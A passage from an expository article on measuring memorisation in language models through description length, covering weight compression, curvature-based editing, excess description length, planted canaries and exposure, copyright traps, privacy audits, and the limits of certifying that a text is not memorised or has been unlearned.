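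Ordinary compression of the weights reveals almost nothing about memorisation, because the weights start as random numbers and training adds more noise, which no compressor can shorten. When the researchers ran the standard compressor bzip2 on the raw weights, the compressed size barely changed during training. They therefore looked for simpler weights that work almost as well.

1. They replace each weight matrix with an approximation made of smaller matrices, if this takes fewer numbers.
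2. They round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. They check that the network's average loss on the training data has changed by less than a tolerance, ε, and reject the attempt if it hasn't stayed within that limit.
4. They compress the result with bzip2.

A search program tries different settings for the first two steps and keeps the smallest file. In the main experiments, ε was 1. This tolerance is loose, since guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of only about 4.7, but other tolerances produced the same pattern.

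When networks were trained with regularisation, meaning penalties or noise that discourage complicated weights, their compressed size rose while they memorised the training examples, then fell as they began to answer new ones correctly. Networks trained without regularisation memorised the training examples but never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

This is what we would expect from comparing the table with the formula, but the compressed sizes are too large to identify either one. A one-layer network of this design has over 200,000 weights, or about 7 million bits at 32 bits each. DeMoss and colleagues report compressing 30 to 40 times better than naive methods, which suggests sizes of very roughly 200,000 bits. That is more than ten times the size of the lookup table and over a thousand times the size of the formula. They also used the compressed sizes to calculate an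 upper bound on each network's error on new examples, but none of the networks compressed well enough for the bound to be informative.

The pattern also depends on the compressor. When the researchers used rounding alone, without the smaller matrices, the compressed sizes were about twice as large. The rise and fall also disappeared for addition and subtraction in networks regularised by weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The researchers' own regulariser penalises matrices that are hard to approximate with smaller ones, so it favours the networks that their compressor compresses well, which probably makes the fall larger.

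Each of these sizes is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights, but there is another upper bound that barely changes during training. A program containing the training code, the formula that generates the equations, the random seed and the number of training steps can reproduce the weights exactly, assuming the arithmetic is reproducible. Such a program might be tens of thousands of bits long, and only the step number changes as training continues. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights may therefore stay low even while the network is memorising. The experiment measures how easily a practical compressor can shorten the weights, which is still informative, but it doesn't show that their Kolmogorov complexity rises and falls.

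The tasks are tiny, and each has an exact rule that makes it unnecessary to store any answers. English text has no such rule, so even a language model that learned grammar perfectly would need extra bits for every phone number it stored. We therefore shouldn't expect its description length to fall in the same way.

### How much room the weights have

For larger models, we can ask how precisely the weights need to be specified. If many nearby settings work almost as well, a rough description is enough. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025) study this with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, which describes how quickly the region of good settings around a trained network shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller.

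Let ε be the increase we accept and V(ε) the volume of nearby settings that stay within it. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A smaller region takes more bits to locate, and the number grows as λ log₂(1/ε). The table shows three imaginary networks, each with two weights, a and b, whose best values are zero.

| Increase in loss | Size of the region grows as | λ | Extra bits if ε becomes 1,024 times smaller |
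|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | ε | 1 | 10 |
| a² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 5 |
| a⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2.5 |

In the last two rows, b has no effect on the loss, so we can set it to anything. A model whose d weights all matter in the ordinary way, as in the first row, has a λ of d/2. Neural networks have a lower λ because many combinations of weights are redundant.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code for n examples that exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n bits. They assume that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their source exactly. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness when applying the theory to language. The theorem gives another upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a shorter code.

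They tested the connection on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at successive stages of training. They rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. To estimate λ, they let the weights drift at random near their trained values and measured how much the average loss increased. Over the selected stages of training, the relationship between the two quantities was almost perfectly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. Models with a higher λ needed more values, so they were less compressible.

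This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities mostly rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily together will be closely correlated. The researchers note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. They also left some stages out of the fits. The relation was looser with other compression methods, and removing whole attention heads (units that combine information from different tokens) gave results too irregular to compare.

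The estimates of λ are also implausibly small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. In theory, each weight should need about λ/d × log₂(1/ε) bits, which for the largest model is less than a millionth of a bit. Any rounding scheme that gives each weight a choice of values needs at least one bit per weight. With the researchers' settings, an estimate of 100 means the random drift raised the average loss by 3.3, far more than the 0.5 they allowed in the rounding test, so the estimate may describe a much wider region than the one that matters for compression. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic and compare them only within one model at different stages.

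Even a perfect estimate of λ would be a single number for everything the model has learned, so a rise could mean that the model has learned more grammar, more facts or more passages by heart. In the grokking experiments, the researchers could interpret a change in the total because they knew the rule and could test whether the network had learned it.

### Removing weights that few texts use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divide the weights into components and use curvature to look for those that matter mainly for memorised text. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction.

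For a single memorised passage, some directions in weight space have high curvature, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single passage and zero on a million others, while a direction used for grammar has a curvature of 1 on all of them. The average curvature over all the texts is about 0.0001 for the first direction and 1 for the second. Low average curvature can therefore be a sign that a direction matters for only a few texts.

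Calculating every curvature exactly is impractical for a large model. Merullo and colleagues approximate the curvatures by recording the inputs to each weight matrix and the gradients at its output over about 20 million tokens. They use these records to split the matrix into components and rank them by estimated curvature. They then keep the highest-ranked components, up to a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. In OLMo 2 7B, they applied this to parts of three of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature.

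They first tried the method on image classifiers, where they could control what the network had to memorise by giving 10% of the training images random labels. After they removed low-curvature components, the network gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So the network still had a general ability to classify images, which the memorised labels had been overriding.

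For the language model, they used training passages that it could continue exactly for 48 tokens, and historical quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply. The table compares their edit with two alternatives. One removes the components that contribute least to each matrix's size, without using any data. The other, BalancedSubnet, switches off individual weights after training on a list of passages to forget. The last column gives the reported perplexities on ordinary text, converted into bits.

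| Version of OLMo 2 7B | Passages continued exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Bits per token on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4.25 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 4.51 |
| Smallest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 4.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 4.56 |

The quotations are the harder test because none of the methods used them to choose what to remove. BalancedSubnet left most of them intact, while the curvature edit removed most of them and made the encoding of ordinary text only about 6% longer. But removing the smallest components worked about as well, so these results don't show that curvature is essential. Curvature had a clear advantage in the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for removing the smallest components. Merullo and colleagues also needed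 examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, although the ranking itself doesn't use any.

The edit damaged some abilities much more than others.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

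In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 rather than 260. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original.

The components that the edit removes therefore contain rare facts and something that arithmetic needs, as well as copied passages. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised some arithmetic, or that precise calculation may use directions that few other tasks use. Both kinds of direction would have low average curvature, so the ranking can't distinguish them.

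The results also don't show that the edit removed the passages. When the researchers changed the position of the prompt, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They don't claim complete removal, and they expect that further training could bring some text back. They tested recitation by greedy decoding, which fails as soon as one wrong token becomes slightly more probable than the right one. The edited model could still encode many of these passages in few bits, so measuring their code lengths before and after the edit would be a better test.

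### Counting the bits absorbed during training

We can also use a model's performance during training to estimate what it has learned, without compressing its weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose this for fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches the model a new ability or brings out one it already had. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a dangerous ability the model already has.

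Imagine that a sender and a receiver have identical copies of the starting model and the same questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, and both then train their copies on it. They do the same with the second answer, and so on. Both copies stay identical throughout, so the sender never has to send any weights. The excess description length (EDL) is

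EDL = (total bits sent) − n × (average bits per new answer under the final model),

where n is the number of training examples. The second term is what n fresh answers would cost after training. The difference is the extra cost of having started without the final model's ability to predict them.

The next table applies the definition to the 2,554 sums modulo 113. It assumes that a model needs 6.82 bits per answer until it can use the rule, and none after that.

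| What happens in training | Bits sent | Bits for as many new answers | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns the rule after 1,000 sums | 6,820 | 0 | 6,820 |
| The model already knows the rule and needs 10 sums to identify the task | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| The model memorises every answer | 17,400 | 17,400 | 0 |

A model that only memorises can't predict the answer to the next sum any better than the last, so each new answer takes the full 6.82 bits to encode. Its EDL is zero even if its weights now contain all 17,400 bits of answers. Donoway and colleagues prove a general version of this for random labels. EDL is designed to exclude rote memorisation, so an auditor can't use a low EDL as evidence that a model has stored nothing.

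EDL can become negative if memorising makes a model worse at predicting new examples. If the model in the last row became confidently wrong and needed 8 bits per new answer, its EDL would be about −3,000 bits. To measure how much the model stored about its training examples, we would have to compare its final code lengths for those examples with its code lengths for new ones. That difference is 17,400 bits in the table's last row and zero in the others.

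EDL doesn't measure the length of the rule either. The formula takes 160 bits, but the first model has an EDL of 6,820 bits because it needed a thousand examples to learn the formula. A slower training method would give a higher figure for the same final ability. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence and advise keeping the training method fixed when comparing results.

They expect EDL per example to fall steadily with more data when fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, and to rise at first when it teaches a new one. They also report that training a small set of added weights stops matching full fine-tuning above a threshold of EDL per trainable weight, roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for eliciting and 1 bit or more for teaching. The paper contains only theory and simplified examples. It takes these figures from a companion study of models with up to 14 billion weights, and its theory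 doesn't yet explain the thresholds.

### Finding one text in the weights

The total description length of a model's weights is far too coarse a measure to detect a single memorised passage. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, while an unfamiliar passage of 50 tokens takes about 200 bits. To detect that passage, we would need to measure the total to within two parts in a billion. The gap between the weights' compressed size and their true complexity is unknown, but surely much larger than 200 bits.

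Curvature showed a similar limit in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the loss curves as the input image changes, rather than as the weights change. During training, the curvature on training images separates from the curvature on new ones at about the point where the model as a whole starts to memorise. But for individual images, curvature did not reflect how many copies the training data contained. To study particular images, the paper uses a counterfactual definition like Chiyuan Zhang's, based on removing an image from the training data.

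In theory, there is a way to start from the weights and test for a particular text. Apart from logarithmic terms, the information that a text x shares with a model M is the same in both directions, so we could ask how much shorter the description of M becomes when x is available:

K(M) − K(M | x).

If M has stored 200 bits about x, someone who has x should be able to describe the weights in about 200 fewer bits. But no known compressor can use a paragraph of English to shorten a file of weights. It would have to identify how training had distributed the paragraph among billions of numbers, and then use that to save 200 bits in a file of 112 billion bits. Measuring how well the model compresses the text avoids this problem, because running the model on the text gives the text's code length directly.

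## What can be proved with random strings planted in the training data?

We can calculate how many bits a model needs to encode an ordinary text, but we can't prove how many bits the text would need without the model. An auditor can get around this by generating a random string and adding it to the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) calls such strings canaries. Because the auditor knows exactly how the canary was drawn, they also know how hard it is to encode for anyone who hasn't seen it.

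### The no-hypercompression inequality

Suppose an auditor draws 20 characters at random from an alphabet of 32. All 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings are equally likely, so the chosen string, called a canary, contains 100 bits. The auditor puts it on a web page and later finds that a new language model encodes it in 60 bits.

The canary is very unlikely to get a code of 60 bits or fewer by luck. A code that short means that the model gives the string a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁰. The model's probabilities for the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates add up to at most 1, so at most 2⁶⁰ candidates can have codes that short. If the model's training had no connection to the canary, the chance that the auditor happened to draw one of them is at most 2⁶⁰/2¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion.

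This is the counting argument from the coin-flip example, applied to the codes of a single model. It also works when the candidates are not equally likely. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) gives the general form, the no-hypercompression inequality. If x comes from a distribution P, and q is any distribution chosen without knowledge of x, then for every c > 0

Pr[−log₂ q(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) − c] ≤ 2⁻ᶜ.

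Wherever q saves at least c bits, P(x) is at most 2⁻ᶜ q(x). The values of q add up to at most 1, so the total probability of all such x under P is at most 2⁻ᶜ.

| Code length of a 100-bit canary | Bits saved | Chance of saving this much if the model is independent of the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | at most 1 in 32 |
| 90 | 10 | at most 1 in 1,024 |
| 60 | 40 | at most 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 5 | 95 | at most 1 in 4 × 10²⁸ |

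The probability that the model is independent of the canary depends both on how likely an independent model would be to show such a saving and on how likely the developer was to collect the page. The second factor hardly matters when the saving is 40 bits. It matters more when the saving is only 5 bits, and an auditor who had good reason to think the developer never collected the page should probably still think so.

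The inequality has no additive constant because it concerns one agreed code, not the shortest program in some language, so it also works for short strings.

### The draw, the code and the number of tests

The canary has to be properly random. *Safe Testing* (2019) cites a finding by Ryabko and Monarev that zip can substantially compress the output of standard random number generators. If an auditor used such a generator, a model could in principle save bits on a canary it had never trained on. A judge would also want to know that the auditor didn't draw a million strings, try them all on the finished model and present the best one as the canary. Depositing the canary with a third party before publication would rule out this kind of selection.

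The auditor also has to choose the code without using the canary. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that anyone who has already seen a string can design a code that encodes it in a single bit. For a language model, the code depends on the weights, the prompt before the canary and how the canary is split into tokens. The weights may depend on the canary, since the test is meant to reveal this, but the auditor should fix the prompt and the tokenisation in advance. An auditor who tries 1,000 prompts and reports the shortest code has to multiply the bound by 1,000, so a saving of 40 bits counts as only about 30.

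The same correction applies to someone who plants 1,000 canaries and reports the best result. Adding up the savings on all of them is often better. If 20 independent canaries save 2 bits each, the total is 40 bits and the bound is again 2⁻⁴⁰, although each canary alone is weak evidence. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* notes that the bound stays valid even if the auditor looks at the first results before deciding whether to run more tests, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

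The total must include canaries that the model encoded in more bits than they contain. A model usually needs slightly more than 100 bits to encode a 100-bit random string it has never seen, just as Chinchilla slightly expanded random data, and these extra bits can cancel out the small savings from weak memorisation.

### Exposure

An auditor can detect weaker signals by comparing the canary with the strings that the draw could have produced instead. Carlini and colleagues choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and draw the digits at random. They sort all the possible versions by code length, shortest first, and call the canary's position in this list its rank. Its exposure is

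exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

Nine digits give a billion candidates, so exposure ranges from 29.9 for the first in the list to 0 for the last. If the model is independent of the canary, the chance of an exposure of at least e is at most 2⁻ᵉ, so an exposure of 20 is as strong evidence as a saving of 20 bits.

Exposure is never smaller than the number of bits saved. If the canary's code takes L bits, at most 2ᴸ candidates can have codes that short, so the canary's rank is at most 2ᴸ. Exposure can also be much larger than the number of bits saved. Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it. The network encoded the whole phrase in 14.63 bits, fewer than for any other candidate. The next shortest code, for 281265117, took 18.56 bits, and the next few candidates were also slight variations on the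 planted number.

The code length alone shows that the network saved at least 15.3 of the 29.9 bits, which gives a bound of about 1 in 40,000. The rank gives a tighter bound of 1 in a billion because it only compares the candidates with each other. The code length also includes the bits needed to encode the opening words, and it increases when the network assigns high probability to other continuations.

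The rank is harder to calculate for long canaries, because no one can score 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. Comparing a canary with a million random alternatives can establish an exposure of only about 20. Carlini and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the code lengths of a sample to estimate how many candidates would beat the canary. This estimate is an extrapolation, not a proof, and it can exceed the true maximum. They report an exposure of 32 for one nine-digit social security number, although the maximum for nine digits is about 30. For long canaries, the bits saved are usually better evidence, because calculating them takes a single run of the model.

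### The first canary experiments

Most of the networks in *The Secret Sharer* were small and of a type that transformers have since replaced, so its figures are mainly of historical interest. The network trained on financial news had about 600,000 weights and fully memorised a nine-digit canary that appeared once in its training data, although the training went through the data several times.

Memorisation began early in training. With a tenth of the data, exposure reached 3 after one pass and 8 after three. In a run with a twentieth of the data, exposure peaked after ten passes, when the network was best at predicting new text. Training for too long was therefore not the cause, contrary to what many people had assumed. Common methods for preventing overtraining didn't stop the memorisation either.

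The amount of other training data made a large difference to how many copies of a canary a model needed to memorise it. A translation network completely memorised a canary that appeared four times among 100,000 sentence pairs. Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, trained on over a billion word sequences, and a canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

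Carlini and colleagues also wrote a search program that tries to recover a canary from the trained network. With about a billion candidates, it always found the canary when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The search would have missed a canary with an exposure of 20, although a network not trained on the canary would reach that exposure less than once in a million draws. Canaries can therefore be used to detect memorisation well before anyone can extract the string.

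To check whether their results also held for real secrets, they trained networks on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an American energy company. The emails contained ten credit card and social security numbers, with estimated exposures from 10 to 52, and the search recovered three of them. This is evidence that results for canaries can also apply to real secrets, at least when the secrets are as random as a card number.

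### The false-positive rate for ordinary text

The same inequality can't be relied on for texts that already exist, because it assumes that the reference model generated the text, and a person wrote it instead. If a model encodes such a passage in 340 fewer bits than the reference model does, we therefore can't conclude that the chance of this happening was at most 2⁻³⁴⁰. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* warns that the guarantee generally fails when the hypothesis under test allows many possible sources, unless the statistician constructs a special code for that set of sources, and we can't list the possible sources of English prose.

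Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an author who sues a developer for training on a text has to show that the test used as evidence would rarely flag a model trained without the text. Measuring this false-positive rate would take repeated retraining without the text, which an outsider can't do for a commercial system.

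Running the test on other texts with the one existing model doesn't measure the false-positive rate for the text in question. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models would predict suspiciously well even without training on it, while predicting every other text normally. The false-positive rate for this text is 50%, but tests on the other texts would suggest zero.

Researchers often use texts published after the model's training cutoff for comparison. These texts mention later events and may differ in style, so a model can predict them less accurately for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces these differences, but the test then works only for texts from that period. The developer may also have stopped collecting from the source long before the official cutoff. The test would then detect nothing, even if the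 model had trained on older texts from that source.

A third approach compares the published text with unpublished drafts. However, publishing a text changes the rest of the web, so a model can depend on the text without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues give a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer later removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because it has trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles that use the name.

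This argument weakens the guarantee for the matched controls that Cooper and colleagues propose. Their 1% error rate assumes that the candidate and the controls are interchangeable, and a famous book is not quite interchangeable with a new one. A difference of a few bits between them could easily come from style or subject. But if a model encodes a 50-token passage in 1 bit and needs at least 70 bits for every passage in the control book, style is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues show that the author can't calculate the false-positive rate, but not that the rate is high.

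They do accept the extraction of long passages as proof. They reason that the false-positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. With 1,000 prompts and 2²⁰⁰ plausible continuations, that would be about 2⁻¹⁹⁰. But no one can count the plausible continuations of an English sentence, and the formula assumes they are all about equally likely. Extraction is convincing evidence, but treating it as proof depends on an unproved lower bound on how many bits the passage needs.

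### Copyright traps and watermarks

Random canaries don't have this problem, because whoever plants them knows all the alternatives and their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that adds a random nine-digit identifier to every article. If there are N possible identifiers and the true one is among the k that the model ranks as most probable, the false-positive rate is at most k/N, however the model was trained. The identifier has to be meaningless, so that no one quotes it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the web page's code, where only a crawler will read it.

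A publisher with many articles can combine very weak signals from individual articles. Suppose the newspaper tests 1,000 articles and compares each article's identifier with 99 other random ones. If the model never trained on the articles, the true identifier should come first in about 10 of the 1,000 comparisons. If it comes first in 40, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is less than one in a trillion. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

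In 2024, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues proposed using random canaries, which they called "copyright traps", for copyright cases. Zhang and colleagues note that Meeus's team didn't rank the trap against its alternatives or bound the false-positive rate, both of which would matter in court.

A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software that writes the text slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour green tokens, and anyone with the key can test for this preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, the test works with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. That share is realistic for fine-tuning on a small dataset, but in a training set of 15 trillion tokens it would be 750 billion tokens, far more than any author writes. The method also requires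 software to write or rewrite the text, and most novelists would refuse to allow that.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes five ways of hiding canaries in documents so that readers and scanners don't notice them. Some of these canaries steer the model towards particular topics, so they can survive paraphrasing of the whole document. The paper reports an AUC above 0.86 after such paraphrasing. The AUC is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a model that trained on the document than to one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. But the paper took the strength of each type of signal from earlier studies of membership inference, so the 0.86 figure is weaker evidence than a test on newly trained models would be.

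A developer who knows about the traps could remove them before training. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) looked at this risk for DNA, using 100 canaries that each appeared between 1 and 20 times. It reports that a data holder could not easily distinguish the canaries from real sequences by statistical features other than length. But the canaries had 64 letters and the real sequences 256, so sorting by length would have found them all. Random strings are much easier to spot in English text, and ordinary gibberish filters might delete them even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything. A model's failure to recall a trap is therefore no evidence that the developer left out the article containing it.

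### Auditing differential privacy

Developers can also plant canaries in their own training data to check their privacy protections. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. The limit is set by a parameter ε, and smaller values mean more privacy. In the simplest form, adding one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε. For a canary that appears once, the chance that the model saves c bits is therefore at most e^ε × 2⁻ᶜ.

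Suppose a developer claims that ε is 1, but the model saves 40 bits on such a canary. If the claim were true, the chance of a saving this large would be at most 2.7 × 2⁻⁴⁰, so the training software almost certainly has an error.

Auditors more often plant some canaries, hold back others and count how many of each group a test flags. If the test flags 50% of the planted canaries and 1% of the others, the privacy parameter ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. The observed rates could be off by chance, so *SnapAudit* (2025), which audits systems that use private examples in the prompt, takes a lower confidence bound on the rate for planted canaries and an upper bound on the rate for the others. It then calculates the smallest ε consistent with both bounds.

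An audit of this kind can only give a lower bound on ε, so a low result may mean that the training is private or that the canaries were weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used gradients to design canaries for image models and obtained lower bounds several times higher than those from earlier work, though the improvement was inconsistent when ε was 1. The earlier canaries had missed a large part of the leakage, and better ones may reveal still more.

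In *The Secret Sharer*, training with differential privacy reduced the estimated exposure of a canary from 31.0 to between 1.1 and 3.2. The reduction occurred even when ε was a billion, a value at which the formal guarantee is meaningless. This suggests that the method can prevent more memorisation than the guarantee implies, but the evidence comes from one small network and one type of canary.

### What a canary shows about other text

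Even a perfectly measured canary may behave differently from the records an auditor cares about. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning models to rewrite emails. The rewritten email in each canary contained a random four-digit code, so the highest possible exposure was 13.3. When the original email in the prompt also contained the code, the models learned to copy it but could not later recall it from a prompt without the code, even after extensive repetition. When the prompt hid the code during training, recall could become reliable.

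Description lengths explain this well. If the code is already in the prompt, a model can copy it using almost zero bits, so storing it would not improve the training score. If the code is not in the prompt, each appearance takes about 13.3 bits to encode until the model has stored it. An auditor who tests only one kind of canary could conclude that a model memorises almost everything or almost nothing, depending on which kind they chose.

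The other canaries in the data also affected the result. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times. Those that appeared twice had exposures well above chance, but exposures fell to chance when every canary appeared twice. The first design had more than ten times as many canary appearances in total. The additional appearances may have taught the model to connect emails with codes, much as Nguyen and colleagues' transformers became better at memorising. A canary near the end of training could also leave a stronger trace than one that appeared more often but earlier.

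A positive result is still valid despite these effects, because other canaries can't make an unrelated model rank the right code first as long as the auditor draws each code independently. But the effects make it risky to conclude anything about real records from a canary that wasn't detected.

Natural text also differs from random strings in ways that could make it easier or harder to store. A passage of prose contains far fewer bits than a random string of the same length, and famous passages appear in many near-copies that reinforce each other, whereas a canary has none. But a random string is so unusual that it may cause larger changes to the weights each time it appears. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which unusual canaries give a better picture of the worst case, while more natural ones are better for reassuring people whose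 data looks similar.

The paper proposes generating canaries with a language model at a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens appear more often. The no-hypercompression inequality can still apply to these canaries, because the auditor can record the probability with which the software drew each one. If a canary had a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of encoding it in 260 bits or fewer. This is probably the closest an auditor can get to a provable test on text that resembles prose.

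All of these methods require someone to plant the canary before training, so they can't help the author of a novel that was already in the data. They also test only the canary, not the text around it. If a model recalls the identifier of a newspaper article, the developer almost certainly trained on a page that contained that identifier, but the model may have stored its nine digits and very little of the article.

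## Can an audit certify that a text is not memorised?

A planted identifier can show that a developer trained a model on an article, but developers and regulators often want assurance that a model does not contain a particular person's address or a particular novel. How much assurance an audit can give depends on the exact claim. The table groups the usual claims by the kind of evidence available for each.

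| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt makes the model output this text | Running the prompt | Provable |
| No short prompt makes the model output it | A search that found nothing | Unrefuted, except for prompts of one or two tokens |
| The model outputs it less than once in 1,000 attempts under a stated procedure | Repeated attempts | Estimated, with a known error rate |
| Training limited what any one record could contribute | A theorem about the training method | Provable, if the developer really used that method |

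A working prompt is a certificate, meaning evidence that anyone can check and that settles the claim. However, Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a change of numerical precision or hardware can alter which token ranks first, and that some commercial systems send the same request to different parts of the model. The auditor therefore needs to describe the set-up precisely, recording the weights, software and settings along with the prompt.

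Failing to find a prompt that makes a model output a text does little to show that the model hasn't memorised it. In Cooper and colleagues' statistical test, the auditor therefore claims memorisation if the text's score exceeds a threshold and otherwise makes no claim. A low score doesn't count as evidence against memorisation, because a different prompt or a different way of choosing tokens might have produced the text.

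### Three thousand failed attempts

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 times to continue the opening of a poem, and it never produces the next lines. If the chatbot produces them with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 3,000 misses is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

For p = 0.1%, this is just under 5%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, at least 95% of such audits would have detected it, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. When the number of attempts is large, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by that number.

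A rate of 0.1% corresponds to a code of 10 bits for the missing lines, given the prompt. The audit could put a lower bound on that code length because it fixed the model, the prompt and the sampling rule. It doesn't give a lower bound on the poem's Kolmogorov complexity, or on its code length after a different prompt.

| Attempts with no reproduction | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) | Code lengths ruled out |
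|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | under 6.6 bits |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | under 10 bits |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | under 20 bits |
| 3 × 10²¹ | 1 in 10²¹ | under 70 bits |

Each extra bit doubles the number of attempts needed. The last row matches one of the thresholds that Cooper and colleagues set for books. They calculate that making that many attempts at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

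An auditor who has the weights can calculate the probability exactly instead of estimating it by sampling. Sampling is useful when the auditor can't see the system's probabilities, or when a claim covers too many outputs to list, such as every paraphrase of a medical record.

The bound holds only for the procedure the auditor tested. The same model may produce the poem much more often with another prompt or at a higher temperature. The 3,000 misses may also come from a filter that blocks the poem after the model has written it. In that case, the auditor can conclude that the service is unlikely to release the poem in response to that request, but can't conclude anything about the weights.

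Auditors who test many texts need a further correction. With 1,000 texts and 3,000 attempts on each, we would expect some of the individual 95% bounds to be wrong. For all 1,000 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each has to rise from 0.1% to 0.33%.

Testing many texts once each estimates how much of the training data a model can reproduce, not whether it has memorised a particular text. If an auditor draws 3,000 passages at random from the training data and greedy decoding reproduces none of them, then probably fewer than 0.1% of all the passages can be reproduced this way. In a collection of a billion passages, up to a million could still be reproducible. Checking everything is not feasible for now. Lemley and Cooper report that the study of 200 books took more than a year of processor time, and those books were about 0.1% of one collection in the training data.

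The developer may also change the system after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied this problem for fairness audits of systems that make yes-or-no decisions. In their set-up, a company can replace its model after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They prove that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions works better than picking them at random. The answers then give no information about how the new model will treat cases the auditor didn't ask about.

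Their theorem concerns average differences between groups of people, so it doesn't directly cover memorisation. If anything, memorisation should be harder to audit, because a stored phone number may appear in response to only a few prompts, which random sampling would almost always miss. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more access than a question-and-answer interface. For memorisation, access to a fixed copy of the weights would solve the problem of a switched model and let auditors compute exact probabilities.

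### Checking whether a model has forgotten

These limits matter in practice for unlearning, where a developer tries to remove a text from a model and then wants to show that it is gone. Developers usually do this by showing that the model no longer produces the text. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides verification methods into behavioural ones, which test what the model does, and parametric ones, which examine its weights. Most auditors use behavioural methods because it is so hard to find one text among billions of weights.

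*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two attacks that defeat unlearning checks based on a model's outputs, and concludes that no existing method of verifying unlearning is both accurate and widely applicable. It proposes looking for internal changes that come from the deleted data rather than from general drift in the model.

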